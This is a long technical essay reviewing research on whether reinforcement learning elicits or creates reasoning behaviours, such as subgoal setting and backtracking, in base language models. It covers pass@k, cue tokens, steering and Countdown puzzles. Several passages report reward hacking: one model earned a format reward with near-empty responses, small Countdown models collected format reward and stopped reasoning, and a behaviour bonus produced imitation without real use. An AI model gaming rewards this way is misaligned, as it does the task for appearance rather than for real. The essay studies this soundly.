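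Qwen-2.5-32B had explicit instructions to include the target behaviours in the thoughts when it rewrote the rich set, but not when it rewrote the control set. Llama was therefore learning partly from reasoning that a larger Qwen model had composed. The result shows that a small amount of suitable text can make a base model respond better to reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the original web pages, or ordinary mathematical writing in general, would have done so. It also doesn't separate the effect of subgoal setting from that of the other three behaviours, because the rich set contained all four.

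### Asking for a plan during training

Researchers can also change a model's starting behavior without fine-tuning it first, by changing the prompt it gets during reinforcement learning. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with each of five prompts, which told the model to reason first, write a plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge or list relevant examples. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the requested format. They then tested each model with the prompt it had trained on.

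GPT-4.1-mini counted the four behaviours in roughly 800 responses. Its instructions for subgoal setting and backward chaining appear under each other's names, and the results are probably swapped too, since they show the untrained model working backwards 1,707 times and setting only nine subgoals. The table is therefore based on the assumption that the columns headed "backward chaining" contain the subgoal counts.

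| Instruction | Probable subgoals, prompt only | Probable subgoals, after RL | Average accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason first | 1,542 | 1,354 | 47.0% |
| Write a plan | 2,202 | 2,450 | 45.6% |
| Write code | 2,394 | 1,628 | 46.6% |
| Recall knowledge | 2,794 | 1,180 | 44.0% |
| List examples | 3,159 | 1,545 | 47.6% |

On this reading, reinforcement learning made subgoals more frequent when the prompt asked for a plan and less frequent with all the other prompts. But the model trained to plan had the second-lowest accuracy of the five. All five were more accurate than the original model, which scored 40.6%, so they improved whether their subgoals became more or less frequent. If the columns are labelled correctly, the trained models stated between 8 and 19 subgoals each, too few to explain much of the improvement. The differences in accuracy between prompts are small, and the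 researchers tested each model only once, so the ranking may not be reliable.

Asking a model for a plan doesn't guarantee that it will learn to write one during training. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B with the planning prompt, it learned to earn the format reward with responses that had almost no content. Its responses to the mathematics benchmarks shrank to an average of nine tokens, and it got none of those problems right.

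### Are the starting behaviours necessary?

Gandhi and colleagues say that the four behaviours are a causal factor in improvement and that certain behaviours are necessary for it. The priming experiments support the causal claim for the four as a group, in small models and mostly on one puzzle. Necessity is harder to show, because Llama failed to develop the behaviours in one training setup, but a different reward or a longer run might have brought them out.

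*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) reports that when only correct answers were rewarded, search behaviours such as backtracking emerged in just one of the models tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only in mathematics. With a small added reward for longer reasoning, even if the answer was wrong, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also began to backtrack, without any priming. In one response, it derived that a side of a rectangle had length zero, noted that a rectangle has a nonzero area, went back to find the mistake and eventually reached the correct answer.

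Ye and colleagues used a larger Llama than Gandhi and colleagues did, and it had already been instruction-tuned, so it may have backtracked occasionally from the start. They think such behaviours are present but infrequent in pretraining data. They support their claim mainly with selected responses, without reporting how often each behaviour occurred, and they did not measure subgoal setting. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a model must show these behaviours at a noticeable rate before reinforcement learning can use them.

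Rewarding the behaviours themselves seems to work less well. Jin and colleagues added 0.1 to the reward for each of their four search behaviours that appeared in a response. Verification rose from 28% of responses to 67%, and recovery from mistakes rose from 40% to 87%. But the model scored only 7.8% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. When training rewarded the answer alone, the model scored 16.3%, even though recovery from mistakes fell to 11%. Jin and colleagues suspect that the bonus taught the model to imitate the behaviours without using them to solve the problem.

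## What the model could already do before reinforcement learning

The simplest way to find out whether reinforcement learning taught a model to reflect is to sample the model from before that training and read its responses. Liu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained. They gave it 500 problems from the MATH training set in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's prompt format, then used a word list and a language-model judge to look for self-reflection in its responses.

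The base model already reflected in a fair number of responses, so reinforcement learning did not create the habit. In one response, it was counting the entries in the first rows of Pascal's triangle when it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula. In another, it found that an equation had no valid solution and proposed looking for a mistake and rechecking the conditions of the problem. A third contains "Aha!". DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often on the same problems, but more reflection did not necessarily lead to more correct answers.

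Liu and colleagues did not count subgoals. The third response comes close to stating one, since it proposes repeatedly using a trigonometric identity to simplify one side of the equation, but it doesn't give a target expression.

A base model's apparent ability also depends heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the question, 50.6% in Qwen's own chat format, and none in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's format. If training started from that last format, almost all of the model's final accuracy would seem to come from reinforcement learning, even though much of it would be mathematics the model could already do with a more suitable prompt.

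### Whether base models catch up with enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to test whether base models can solve the same problems as their trained versions when both get many attempts. For mathematics, it compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions trained by zero RL, using the same prompt for both.

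The trained models were more accurate at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't also solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ones.

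Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, offer an explanation for why the curves cross. They sampled 256 responses per problem and grouped those with similar text. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of groups of wrong responses from 88.2 to 46.1, which helps pass@1. But it also reduced the average number of groups of correct responses from 4.4 to 3.3. A model that loses some of its rarer solutions may stop solving a few problems altogether. However, the grouping depends on shared character sequences, so two responses that use the same method in different words can end up in different groups.

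Base models don't always catch up with their trained versions as k increases. Zeng and colleagues found that Mistral-Small-24B scored 13 to 30 points higher after training, averaged over AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, at every k they tested up to 128. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models, including several that Zeng and colleagues had trained with the same basic method, so the different result for Mistral may have more to do with the starting model than with the algorithm. Mistral almost never checked its work before training, so it may have had more to gain. Its base version might still have caught up at a larger k.

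Longer training may also matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, apparently ProRL, that found new reasoning patterns after training. That study suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before the models could explore properly. It also reported some loss in pass@k. ProRL started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, as Matsutani and colleagues point out, so it can't show what reinforcement learning adds to a base model.

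### Why success in a thousand attempts is weak evidence

Guessing can inflate pass@k on AIME, as it can in Countdown. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing at random gives a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts.

Now consider a model that can carry out every step of a solution but must make ten choices to reach it, and makes each one correctly half the time. It solves the problem about once in 1,024 attempts, which gives it a pass@1024 of 63%. This is practically the same score as the guesser's, though the guesser answers without any understanding of the problem. If training raised the model's success on each choice from 50% to 95%, its pass@1 would rise from 0.1% to 60%. The base model already had the solution in the sense that it sometimes wrote it, but it could not reliably choose the right steps, and much of the purpose of subgoal setting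 is to choose what to do next.

Because a model can guess a correct answer, Yue and colleagues checked by hand some of the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model solved 25 such problems and wrote at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six, leaving aside one ambiguous case. The trained model did about as well, with 23 of 25 and four of six. These checks show that not all of the base model's rare successes were guesses, but the AIME sample is very small.

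Wen and colleagues checked reasoning on a larger scale using CoT-Pass@K, a measure they proposed that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers inspected doubtful cases by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

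The base model quickly caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k as k increased. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024, but the base model still caught up on MATH-500 and AMC 2023. Wen and colleagues say the base model may already have been able to solve the problems in those two benchmarks, or its pretraining data may have included their solutions.

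The AIME result supports the view that the base model's success at large k comes partly from guessing. The estimate of how much comes from guessing depends on the judge. If the judge is more likely to reject valid solutions that are untidy or skip steps, it will underrate the base model in particular. The hand inspection makes a large error of this kind less likely.

Programming is a better test, because a model can rarely guess a program that passes every test case, but the results also conflict. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Yue and colleagues found that a different model's starting version caught up with the trained one on the same benchmark. Both starting models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the disagreement isn't limited to base models. Whether reinforcement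 learning extends what a model can solve seems to depend on how the training was done.

### Two tokens at the start of a response

If a base model already has a useful way of working, it should be possible to bring it out without changing any weights. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* by supplying the first two tokens of each response. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was the word "Okay". This opening raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version trained by zero RL scored 75%.

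The researchers chose the opening without using any correct answers. They first listed 20 openings that the base model was fairly likely to write. With each, they sampled 16 responses to each of 30 training problems, then kept the opening that led to the most agreement among the final answers. For Qwen3-14B, this method selected "Alright" followed by a comma, which raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 72% to 87%.

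Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. In 300 steps of GRPO, the probability that Olmo-3-7B would start with its cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.04 to 0.58. When the researchers supplied the cue throughout training, accuracy started high and improved only a little. Supplying the cue alone raised accuracy about as much as 100 training steps did for Olmo and 50 did for Qwen. Most of the benefit in these runs therefore seems to have come from starting more often in a way that already worked.

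The cue also made Olmo's responses longer, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700. To test whether the extra length explained the improvement, Wang and colleagues cut the responses off at the same number of tokens with and without the cue. The cue gave higher accuracy at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards, so length alone can't explain the improvement. Some other openings led to responses about twice as long as those with the cue, but their accuracy was lower than with no cue.

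### How "chicken" became a reasoning cue

The word "Okay" contains no information about how to solve a problem, so its effect probably comes from Olmo's mid-training data, where 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with it. Wang and colleagues tested this by editing the data and repeating mid-training with 10 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. Before the edit, the model solved only 2.4% of the MATH-500 problems when its response began with "Chicken". It tended to continue with words such as "Little", and in one case it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, it solved 37.2% with the same opening, which it typically followed with a comma and "let" or "so". Elsewhere it still used "chicken" for the bird or the food.

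After the edit, "Okay" no longer appeared in the mid-training data, but it still worked, with 38.3% accuracy. It had already helped before mid-training began, so the model must have learned part of the association earlier. In a second edit, the researchers replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay" in short question-and-answer documents. Responses that began with "Okay" then usually contained a new question instead of a solution, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

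Instructions can work the same way. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. "Think step by step" reached 15%.

These edits are unusually direct evidence that a base model can learn a style of reasoning from examples and then use it only when something triggers it. Reinforcement learning can then make the trigger more frequent.

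The result may not apply to every base model. Olmo and SmolLM3, the two models in the data experiments, both learned from synthetic reasoning traces, which often begin in similar ways. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. A cue also has to come early. When they inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's responses, accuracy was 69–71%. When they inserted it at the start of the third, fourth, fifth or sixth, accuracy was 23–30%, below the 38% they measured without a cue in the same test.

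The openings also bring out different behaviour. Phrases that signal checking appeared in 97% of responses that began with the "Okay" cue but in only 5% of those that began with "To". The "To" responses read more like a textbook, with phrases such as "First, we need to find". Responses with a third opening, "Problem", were correct only 6.3% of the time. In one example with this opening, the model restated the task and listed steps but never calculated the answer, so a base model can evidently write out a plan without carrying it out.

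### Choices in the middle of a harder solution

MATH-500 is fairly easy for current models, so a good start may be enough to solve many of its problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked how much an opening word helps on harder problems. They used all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. Training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

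The trained model almost always began with "Alright", so the researchers made the base model begin with it too. They also tested a method that combines the two models. The base model samples each token as usual unless the two models, given the text so far, differ on the most likely next token. In that case, the method uses the trained model's most likely token. These replacements made up about 4% of the tokens.

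| How Qwen3-4B-Base writes its response | Pass@1 | Share of the gain from RL |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Starting with "Alright", with its own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| With the trained model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Fully trained model, for comparison | 19.3% | 100% |

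The opening word recovers about a third of the gain. The trained model's later choices add another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. Less random sampling at those positions can't alone explain this, because using the base model's own top choice there helps much less.

Zhang and colleagues' result limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the Olmo experiment. A good opening can be nearly enough to match reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and still leave most of the gain on AIME unexplained. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because the two studies used different base models and training runs, and a short opening will match reinforcement learning more easily if the training achieved less. Wang and colleagues also found improvements on AIME 2024 with their own cues. Even so, Zhang and colleagues tested the opening and the later choices on the same model and problems, so their comparison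 of the two is fairly convincing.

Another result from the Olmo study is that the base and trained models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first two positions and only slightly afterwards. This need not conflict with the previous point, because those figures are averages over many responses. If a few important tokens change in each response, but at different places, the average difference at any one position will be small.

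### What the later choices contain

The trained model supplied four percent of the tokens in these responses, or about 250 per response. Each one became part of the text that the base model had to continue. With the replacements, responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's usual 3,248.

The most noticeable replacements were words such as "Wait", which the trained model used about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried inserting "Wait" by fixed rules. When they forced it wherever the base model started a new heading just after a formula, accuracy dropped from 10.0% to 4.5%. When they forced it wherever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens, accuracy was 6.3%, and all 282 responses with at least six insertions were wrong. The trained model's use of "Wait" seems to help only when it comes at the right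 moment and the model has something useful to reconsider. More selective rules might work better.

Reflective words were also only a small part of what changed. The researchers examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 2.6% were openings, pauses or related reflective words, 2.2% were numbers, and about 75% were ordinary content words, many of them just paraphrases.

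The study has no category for subgoals, but subgoals could be among these ordinary words and numbers. In the Countdown example, suppose the base model would have written 7 instead of 8 in "first I need to make 8." The study would count the trained model's replacement as one changed number, even though it would redirect the whole solution. Measuring how often this happens would require sorting the replacements by their role in the solution instead of by type of word.

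The replacements also weaken one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. The researchers took 16 responses from a trained model to each of two AIME problems and calculated the base model's perplexity on them. The perplexity was low, similar to that of the responses the base model was most likely to generate. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning was already among the base model's likely outputs.

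But perplexity averages over all tokens, so a small number of unlikely choices may barely raise it. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 95% to each of 960 tokens in a solution and 5% to each of the other 40. The perplexity is about 1.18, compared with 1.05 if every token had a probability of 95%. The chance that the base model would make all 40 unlikely choices is about 1 in 10⁵². The chance of writing some equally good solution would be much higher, since many of the 40 could be differences in wording. Still, low perplexity doesn't show that the base model would make the choices that matter.

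### Sharpening what the base model prefers

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates a model's output on the responses it was already most likely to give. Power sampling can imitate this effect without training. It aims to sample whole responses in proportion to their original probability raised to a power, which was 4 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A response that was three times as likely as another then becomes 81 times as likely. The algorithm approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response.

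On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 84.4%. On AIME, power sampling did no better than always choosing the most likely next token. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

This is evidence against the idea that training only strengthens the base model's existing preferences, but not against elicitation in general. Power sampling favours responses that were already likely, whether right or wrong, while reinforcement learning favours responses that earn a reward. If the base model uses a correct method once in a thousand attempts, power sampling would make that method even rarer, but reinforcement learning could make it common.

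Combining the two models also affects the argument over pass@k. At k = 256, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the base model with replacements 67.5%. Some of these correct answers will be luck, since random guesses would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is less certain. Taking 92% of the responses from the trained model and the rest from the base model gave only 61.5%.

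So the trained model had learned choices that helped on problems it didn't solve itself in 256 attempts. Its pass@256 understates the value of what it learned, perhaps because its outputs had also become less varied. This doesn't show that any of the choices were new to the base model. The replacement method also uses more computation for the same number of attempts, because it runs both models at every token.

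### Steering a base model towards planning

The most relevant of these experiments for subgoals changes the base model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether a base model could use the same kinds of steps as a trained model if something told it when to use them. Their method works as follows:

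1. Collect sentences from the trained model's reasoning and average its activations over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each average using a few learned features, sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. A language model then names the categories from examples.
2. For each category, learn a vector that can be added to the base model's activations to make it more likely to write what the trained model wrote.
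3. When solving a new problem, compare the two models' next tokens. Wherever they disagree, use the trained model's activations to choose a category, and add that category's vector to the base model's activations.

The base model still writes every token and is steered at only about 5–12% of them. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for four models trained directly from Qwen2.5 base models by reinforcement learning.

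| Size | Base model | Steered base model | Trained model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap across three mathematics benchmarks, but only about 11% for models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation also gives it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may simply be worse at capturing what the imitating models learned.

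The choice of category matters. Averaged over MATH-500 and GSM8K, steering recovered about 77% of the gap for the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models, but only 20–28% when the categories were chosen at random. With random vectors of the same size, the base model did worse than it did without steering.

The steered behaviours included subgoal setting, at least in a closely related form. "Step-by-Step Planning" made up 16–17% of the steered tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and "Problem Decomposition" made up 14% for the 32-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The smallest model had a category for announcing the next task, with the example "Determine the vacation liability:". These categories cover more than stated intermediate results, and they differ between models.

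One published example shows that steering can lead a model to a correct answer without a proof. The problem asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model alone got it wrong. The steered 32-billion-parameter model broke the problem into steps and first got 1. It then wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and got the correct answer, 17. But it never proved that no other values could do better, and wrote only that these seemed to give the maximum.

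Three things make the 76% an unreliable measure of the share of reasoning that the base model already had. The trained model still decided where to steer and which category to use, and the researchers had fitted the vectors to its writing. The trained models were also told to reason step by step, while the base models got only a plain question-and-answer format, so some of the gap may have come from the prompt. Finally, recovery was lower for the two larger models on MATH-500, where training had added the most.

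More importantly for subgoals, Venhoff and colleagues did not test the planning categories separately, so most of the benefit could have come from the categories for calculation and algebra. Turning off only the planning vectors and measuring the drop in accuracy would show how much planning contributed.

### When the parts exist but don't produce the behaviour

A base model can also contain part of what is needed for a behaviour without showing that behaviour. In *Reasoning Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues used a base model's activations to find a direction related to backtracking. Adding this direction to the base model's own activations did not cause backtracking, but adding it to the activations of a reasoning model trained from that base model did.

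The reasoning model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, according to *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models*, a workshop paper on the same research. This model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the result is about fine-tuning on traces, not outcome-based reinforcement learning. But it shows why "the base model already had it" can be ambiguous. Llama-3.1-8B already represented something the fine-tuned model would use for backtracking, but needed further training before that representation led to backtracking. This is closer to composition than to elicitation, because training seems to have connected an existing representation to a new use.

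### Whether base models already set subgoals

Most of these studies measured accuracy, reflection or both, so they give little direct evidence about subgoal setting. The exceptions suggest that base models often state subgoals already, and that in the models tested this behaviour is elicited rather than created by training. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of responses with subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold in the two smallest Qwen models. That share must have started above zero and, because it can't exceed 100%, at no more than about 25%. In Taveekitworachai and colleagues' prompting experiment, Qwen2.5-7B without further training stated about two subgoals per response when asked to reason first, if the published column labels are swapped.

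It is less clear whether the models could already choose good subgoals and follow them through before reinforcement learning. The "Problem" opening shows that Olmo could list steps and then fail to carry them out. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that Qwen3-4B-Base could continue a good solution once the trained model had made some of the choices, but often didn't make those choices itself. Whether training elicited the whole procedure or composed it from parts depends on whether the base model ever makes all of these choices together.

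A more direct test would start from problems that the base model rarely solves. Researchers could take the sentence stating the first subgoal in a trained model's correct solution, give the base model only that sentence, and let it continue. They would compare the results with those from a subgoal the base model proposed itself. If the base model usually succeeded with the trained model's subgoal but seldom proposed it, it would already be able to carry out the plan but not to choose it. Zhou and Li did something similar for Countdown by supplying an opening move, but they gave it to a model already trained by reinforcement learning.

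## Puzzles and proofs whose decomposition can be read from the answer

Most of the evidence about subgoals so far depends on using a judge, a word list or a researcher to classify sentences in a trace. Some tasks avoid this problem because the answer has parts that a program can identify. The Countdown solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 contains a smaller task, making 8 out of 30, 25 and 3, which a program can find by parsing the expression. A program can also read the structure of a formal proof, including where it splits into cases or proves an intermediate claim.

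### Turning solutions into patterns

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree. The root is the last operation performed, and the expressions on either side of it are smaller trees. In (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, the root is the multiplication, with the expression that makes 8 on one side and 4 on the other.

Replacing the numbers with letters turns a solution into a pattern. The researchers merge expressions that describe the same calculation. For example, 9 × (3 + 2) and (3 + 2) × 9 both become (A + B) × C. This leaves 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four, 558 for five and 3,494 for six.

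A four-number pattern is balanced if the root has two numbers on each side, left-heavy if three are on the left, and right-heavy if three are on the right. Because order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication, the researchers put the part with more numbers first, so only patterns with subtraction or division at the root can be right-heavy.

Countdown puzzle generators usually produce some patterns far more often than others. They typically choose a random tree, random operations and random numbers, and keep the puzzle if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. This process can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. The limit on the result also favours addition and subtraction, which land in the range about half the time with random numbers, compared with about 5% for multiplication and division. Of the 114 patterns for three and four numbers, 18 solved none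 of 10,000 puzzles from a widely used dataset. A model could therefore score well on such a dataset without learning the harder patterns.

Park and colleagues reversed the process by starting with the patterns. For each one, they drew numbers until they had 4,000 puzzles or had tried 10 million combinations. All but 15 patterns reached 4,000. They set aside ten puzzles per pattern for testing, which left about 419,000 for training.

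### Larger puzzles than the model trained on

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. A correct expression earned a reward of 0.9, and the right format earned another 0.1. They then tested the models on new puzzles of the same sizes and on puzzles with five or six numbers, sampling 32 responses to each. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

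| Numbers in the puzzle | Pass@32 before RL | Pass@32 after RL | Average accuracy after RL | Puzzles with all 32 responses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 0% | 94% | 82% | 60% |
| 5 (not in training) | 2% | 68% | 36% | 13% |
| 6 (not in training) | 1% | 41% | 10% | 0% |

The base model's 42% on three-number puzzles is close to what guessing would achieve, since there are at most 108 expressions to try. Guessing is much less likely to explain the trained model's 68% on five-number puzzles, which have up to 66,960 expressions (558 patterns times 120 orders). The 32 responses of 2,048 tokens have room for only a few thousand attempts, though some puzzles will have several solutions.

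A model could still solve larger puzzles by repeating a familiar procedure more times. Park and colleagues call this length generalisation, and distinguish it from compositional generalisation, in which the model combines known operations in an arrangement it did not train on.

### A family of patterns left out of training

To test for compositional generalisation, they removed the pattern A/B + C from the training data, along with 14 related four-number patterns. Six of these contain it directly, such as (A/B + C) × D, and eight turn into it after one operation, such as A/(B + C) + D.

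They then sampled 1,024 responses to every test puzzle from the base model and from a model trained on the reduced data. Each response was limited to 2,048 tokens. This made the token budget per puzzle 512 times the training budget of four attempts of 1,024 tokens each. In the table, "matching puzzles" are the ten test puzzles built from the pattern in that row, with 10,240 responses in total.

| Pattern left out of training | Base model: all uses | Base model: correct uses on matching puzzles | After RL: all uses | After RL: correct uses on matching puzzles |
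|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 1,335 | 127 | 5,705 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 914 | 24 | 9,897 | 7,159 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 18 | 0 | 2,445 | 619 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 19 | 0 | 3,918 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 29 | 0 | 582 | 21 |

The base model could write all of these patterns but rarely used them on puzzles they would solve. After training, it used A/B + C correctly in more than half of its responses to puzzles that this pattern solves. It began producing this three-number pattern before related four-number patterns, which suggests that it was reusing a smaller solution inside larger ones.

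Elicitation is a reasonable description for A/B + C. If the base model had spread its 1,335 uses of the pattern evenly over the 180 three-number test puzzles and ordered the numbers at random, only about 12 would have been correct uses on matching puzzles. There were 127, so the model already had some weak tendency to use the pattern in the right place. The last three patterns in the table are better candidates for composition. The base model never used them correctly on matching puzzles, though with 10,240 responses per pattern, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Park and colleagues leave open whether training introduces such reasoning or recovers reasoning the model already had.

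They say that the model received no training signal on the missing patterns, but this may be too strong. They describe removing only the puzzles built from those patterns, and some of the remaining puzzles may also be solvable with a missing pattern. Suppose a training puzzle built from A × B/C has the numbers 6, 2 and 3 and the target 4, because 6 × 2/3 = 4. A rollout that answered 6/3 + 2 would also earn the full reward. Such coincidences would give the model far less practice with the missing patterns than with the others, but possibly some. Removing every puzzle that can be solved with a missing pattern would rule this out.

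The variety of puzzles also affected whether training worked. The smaller models often learned to collect the 0.1 reward for format and stopped reasoning about the puzzle. This is easy to explain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which initially solved only about 2% of three-number puzzles per attempt. A group of four rollouts would contain a correct answer only 8% of the time, so in most groups only format could distinguish the rollouts. A group of 16 would contain one 28% of the time, and the researchers found that starting with groups of this size helped.

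Even with the larger groups, none of three runs escaped the shortcut when trained only on three-number puzzles, and none of three did when trained without the right-heavy patterns. All three runs escaped it when trained only on four-number puzzles, as did all three trained on a random half of the patterns. The models trained on half the patterns later produced more than 95% of all the patterns for three and four numbers.

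### Choosing a division before its divisor exists

Two puzzles with the target 24 show why the shape of a solution might matter. With the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7, one solution is (5 + 1) × (7 − 3). A model that thinks of 24 as 6 × 4 has two separate subgoals, each of which takes one operation. Even if it writes the expression from left to right, it has already made 6 when it chooses the multiplication sign, and only needs to see that 7 and 3 can make 4.

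With the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, a solution is 8/(3 − 8/3). The calculation goes as follows:

- 8/3 is two and two thirds.
- 3 − 8/3 = 1/3.
- 8 divided by 1/3 is 24.

A model that writes this expression from left to right must choose to divide 8 before it has written the divisor. Dividing also looks like a bad idea, since the target is larger than 8. The choice makes sense only if the model has anticipated that the other three numbers can make 1/3. Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck. A left-heavy solution such as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 avoids this difficulty, because the model has already written the expression for 8 when it chooses to multiply by 4.

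To measure how reliably the trained models used each four-number pattern, the researchers calculated what share of the final answers with that pattern were correct. The table shows the averages.

| Last operation | Shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division | Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |
| Subtraction | Balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
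| Subtraction | Left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | Right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |

Balanced patterns are the most reliable in every column. They also have fewer levels because their two halves don't depend on each other, so their advantage may come from a shorter chain of dependent steps. Comparing left-heavy and right-heavy patterns is a better test of lookahead because both have three levels. The difference between them is large only in the smallest model. In the two larger models it is three points or less, with only two or three training runs each, and it reverses for subtraction in the 7-billion-parameter model.

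To test the explanation, Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write its answers as functions, such as div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))). In this notation, the last operation performed is always written first, so left-heavy solutions require as much lookahead as right-heavy ones. The gap between the two mostly disappeared, as the explanation predicts. But the table shows that models of this size have a gap of only one or two points with ordinary notation, so there was little to remove. The same experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model would be more informative.

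If lookahead is the cause, the small model probably wasn't finding these solutions by backward chaining. With backward chaining, it could set 1/3 as a subgoal and find 3 − 8/3 before writing the complete expression, so the order of the symbols in the answer would hardly matter. One would expect difficulty with right-heavy solutions from a model that mostly writes out whole expressions and checks them.

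This inference is indirect, because the final expression doesn't record how the model found it. The answer (5 + 1) × (7 − 3) has the same tree whether the model first factored 24 and set two subgoals or found the expression by random trial. Park and colleagues did not count stated subgoals in the traces, so their results can't show whether the models that handled more patterns also planned more.

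### Learning the same patterns by imitation

Some structures might be harder for any method to learn, which would explain the order in which a model learns the patterns. To test this, the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same puzzles by supervised fine-tuning. One version learned from correct answers alone, and the other from traces with several random wrong attempts followed by the correct one.

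The model trained to imitate answers alone reached a pass@32 of 82% on four-number puzzles and 33% on five-number puzzles, compared with 94% and 68% for reinforcement learning. The version with random attempts reached only 25% and 4%. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on answers alone learned the right-heavy patterns first and the balanced ones last, the opposite of the order under reinforcement learning.

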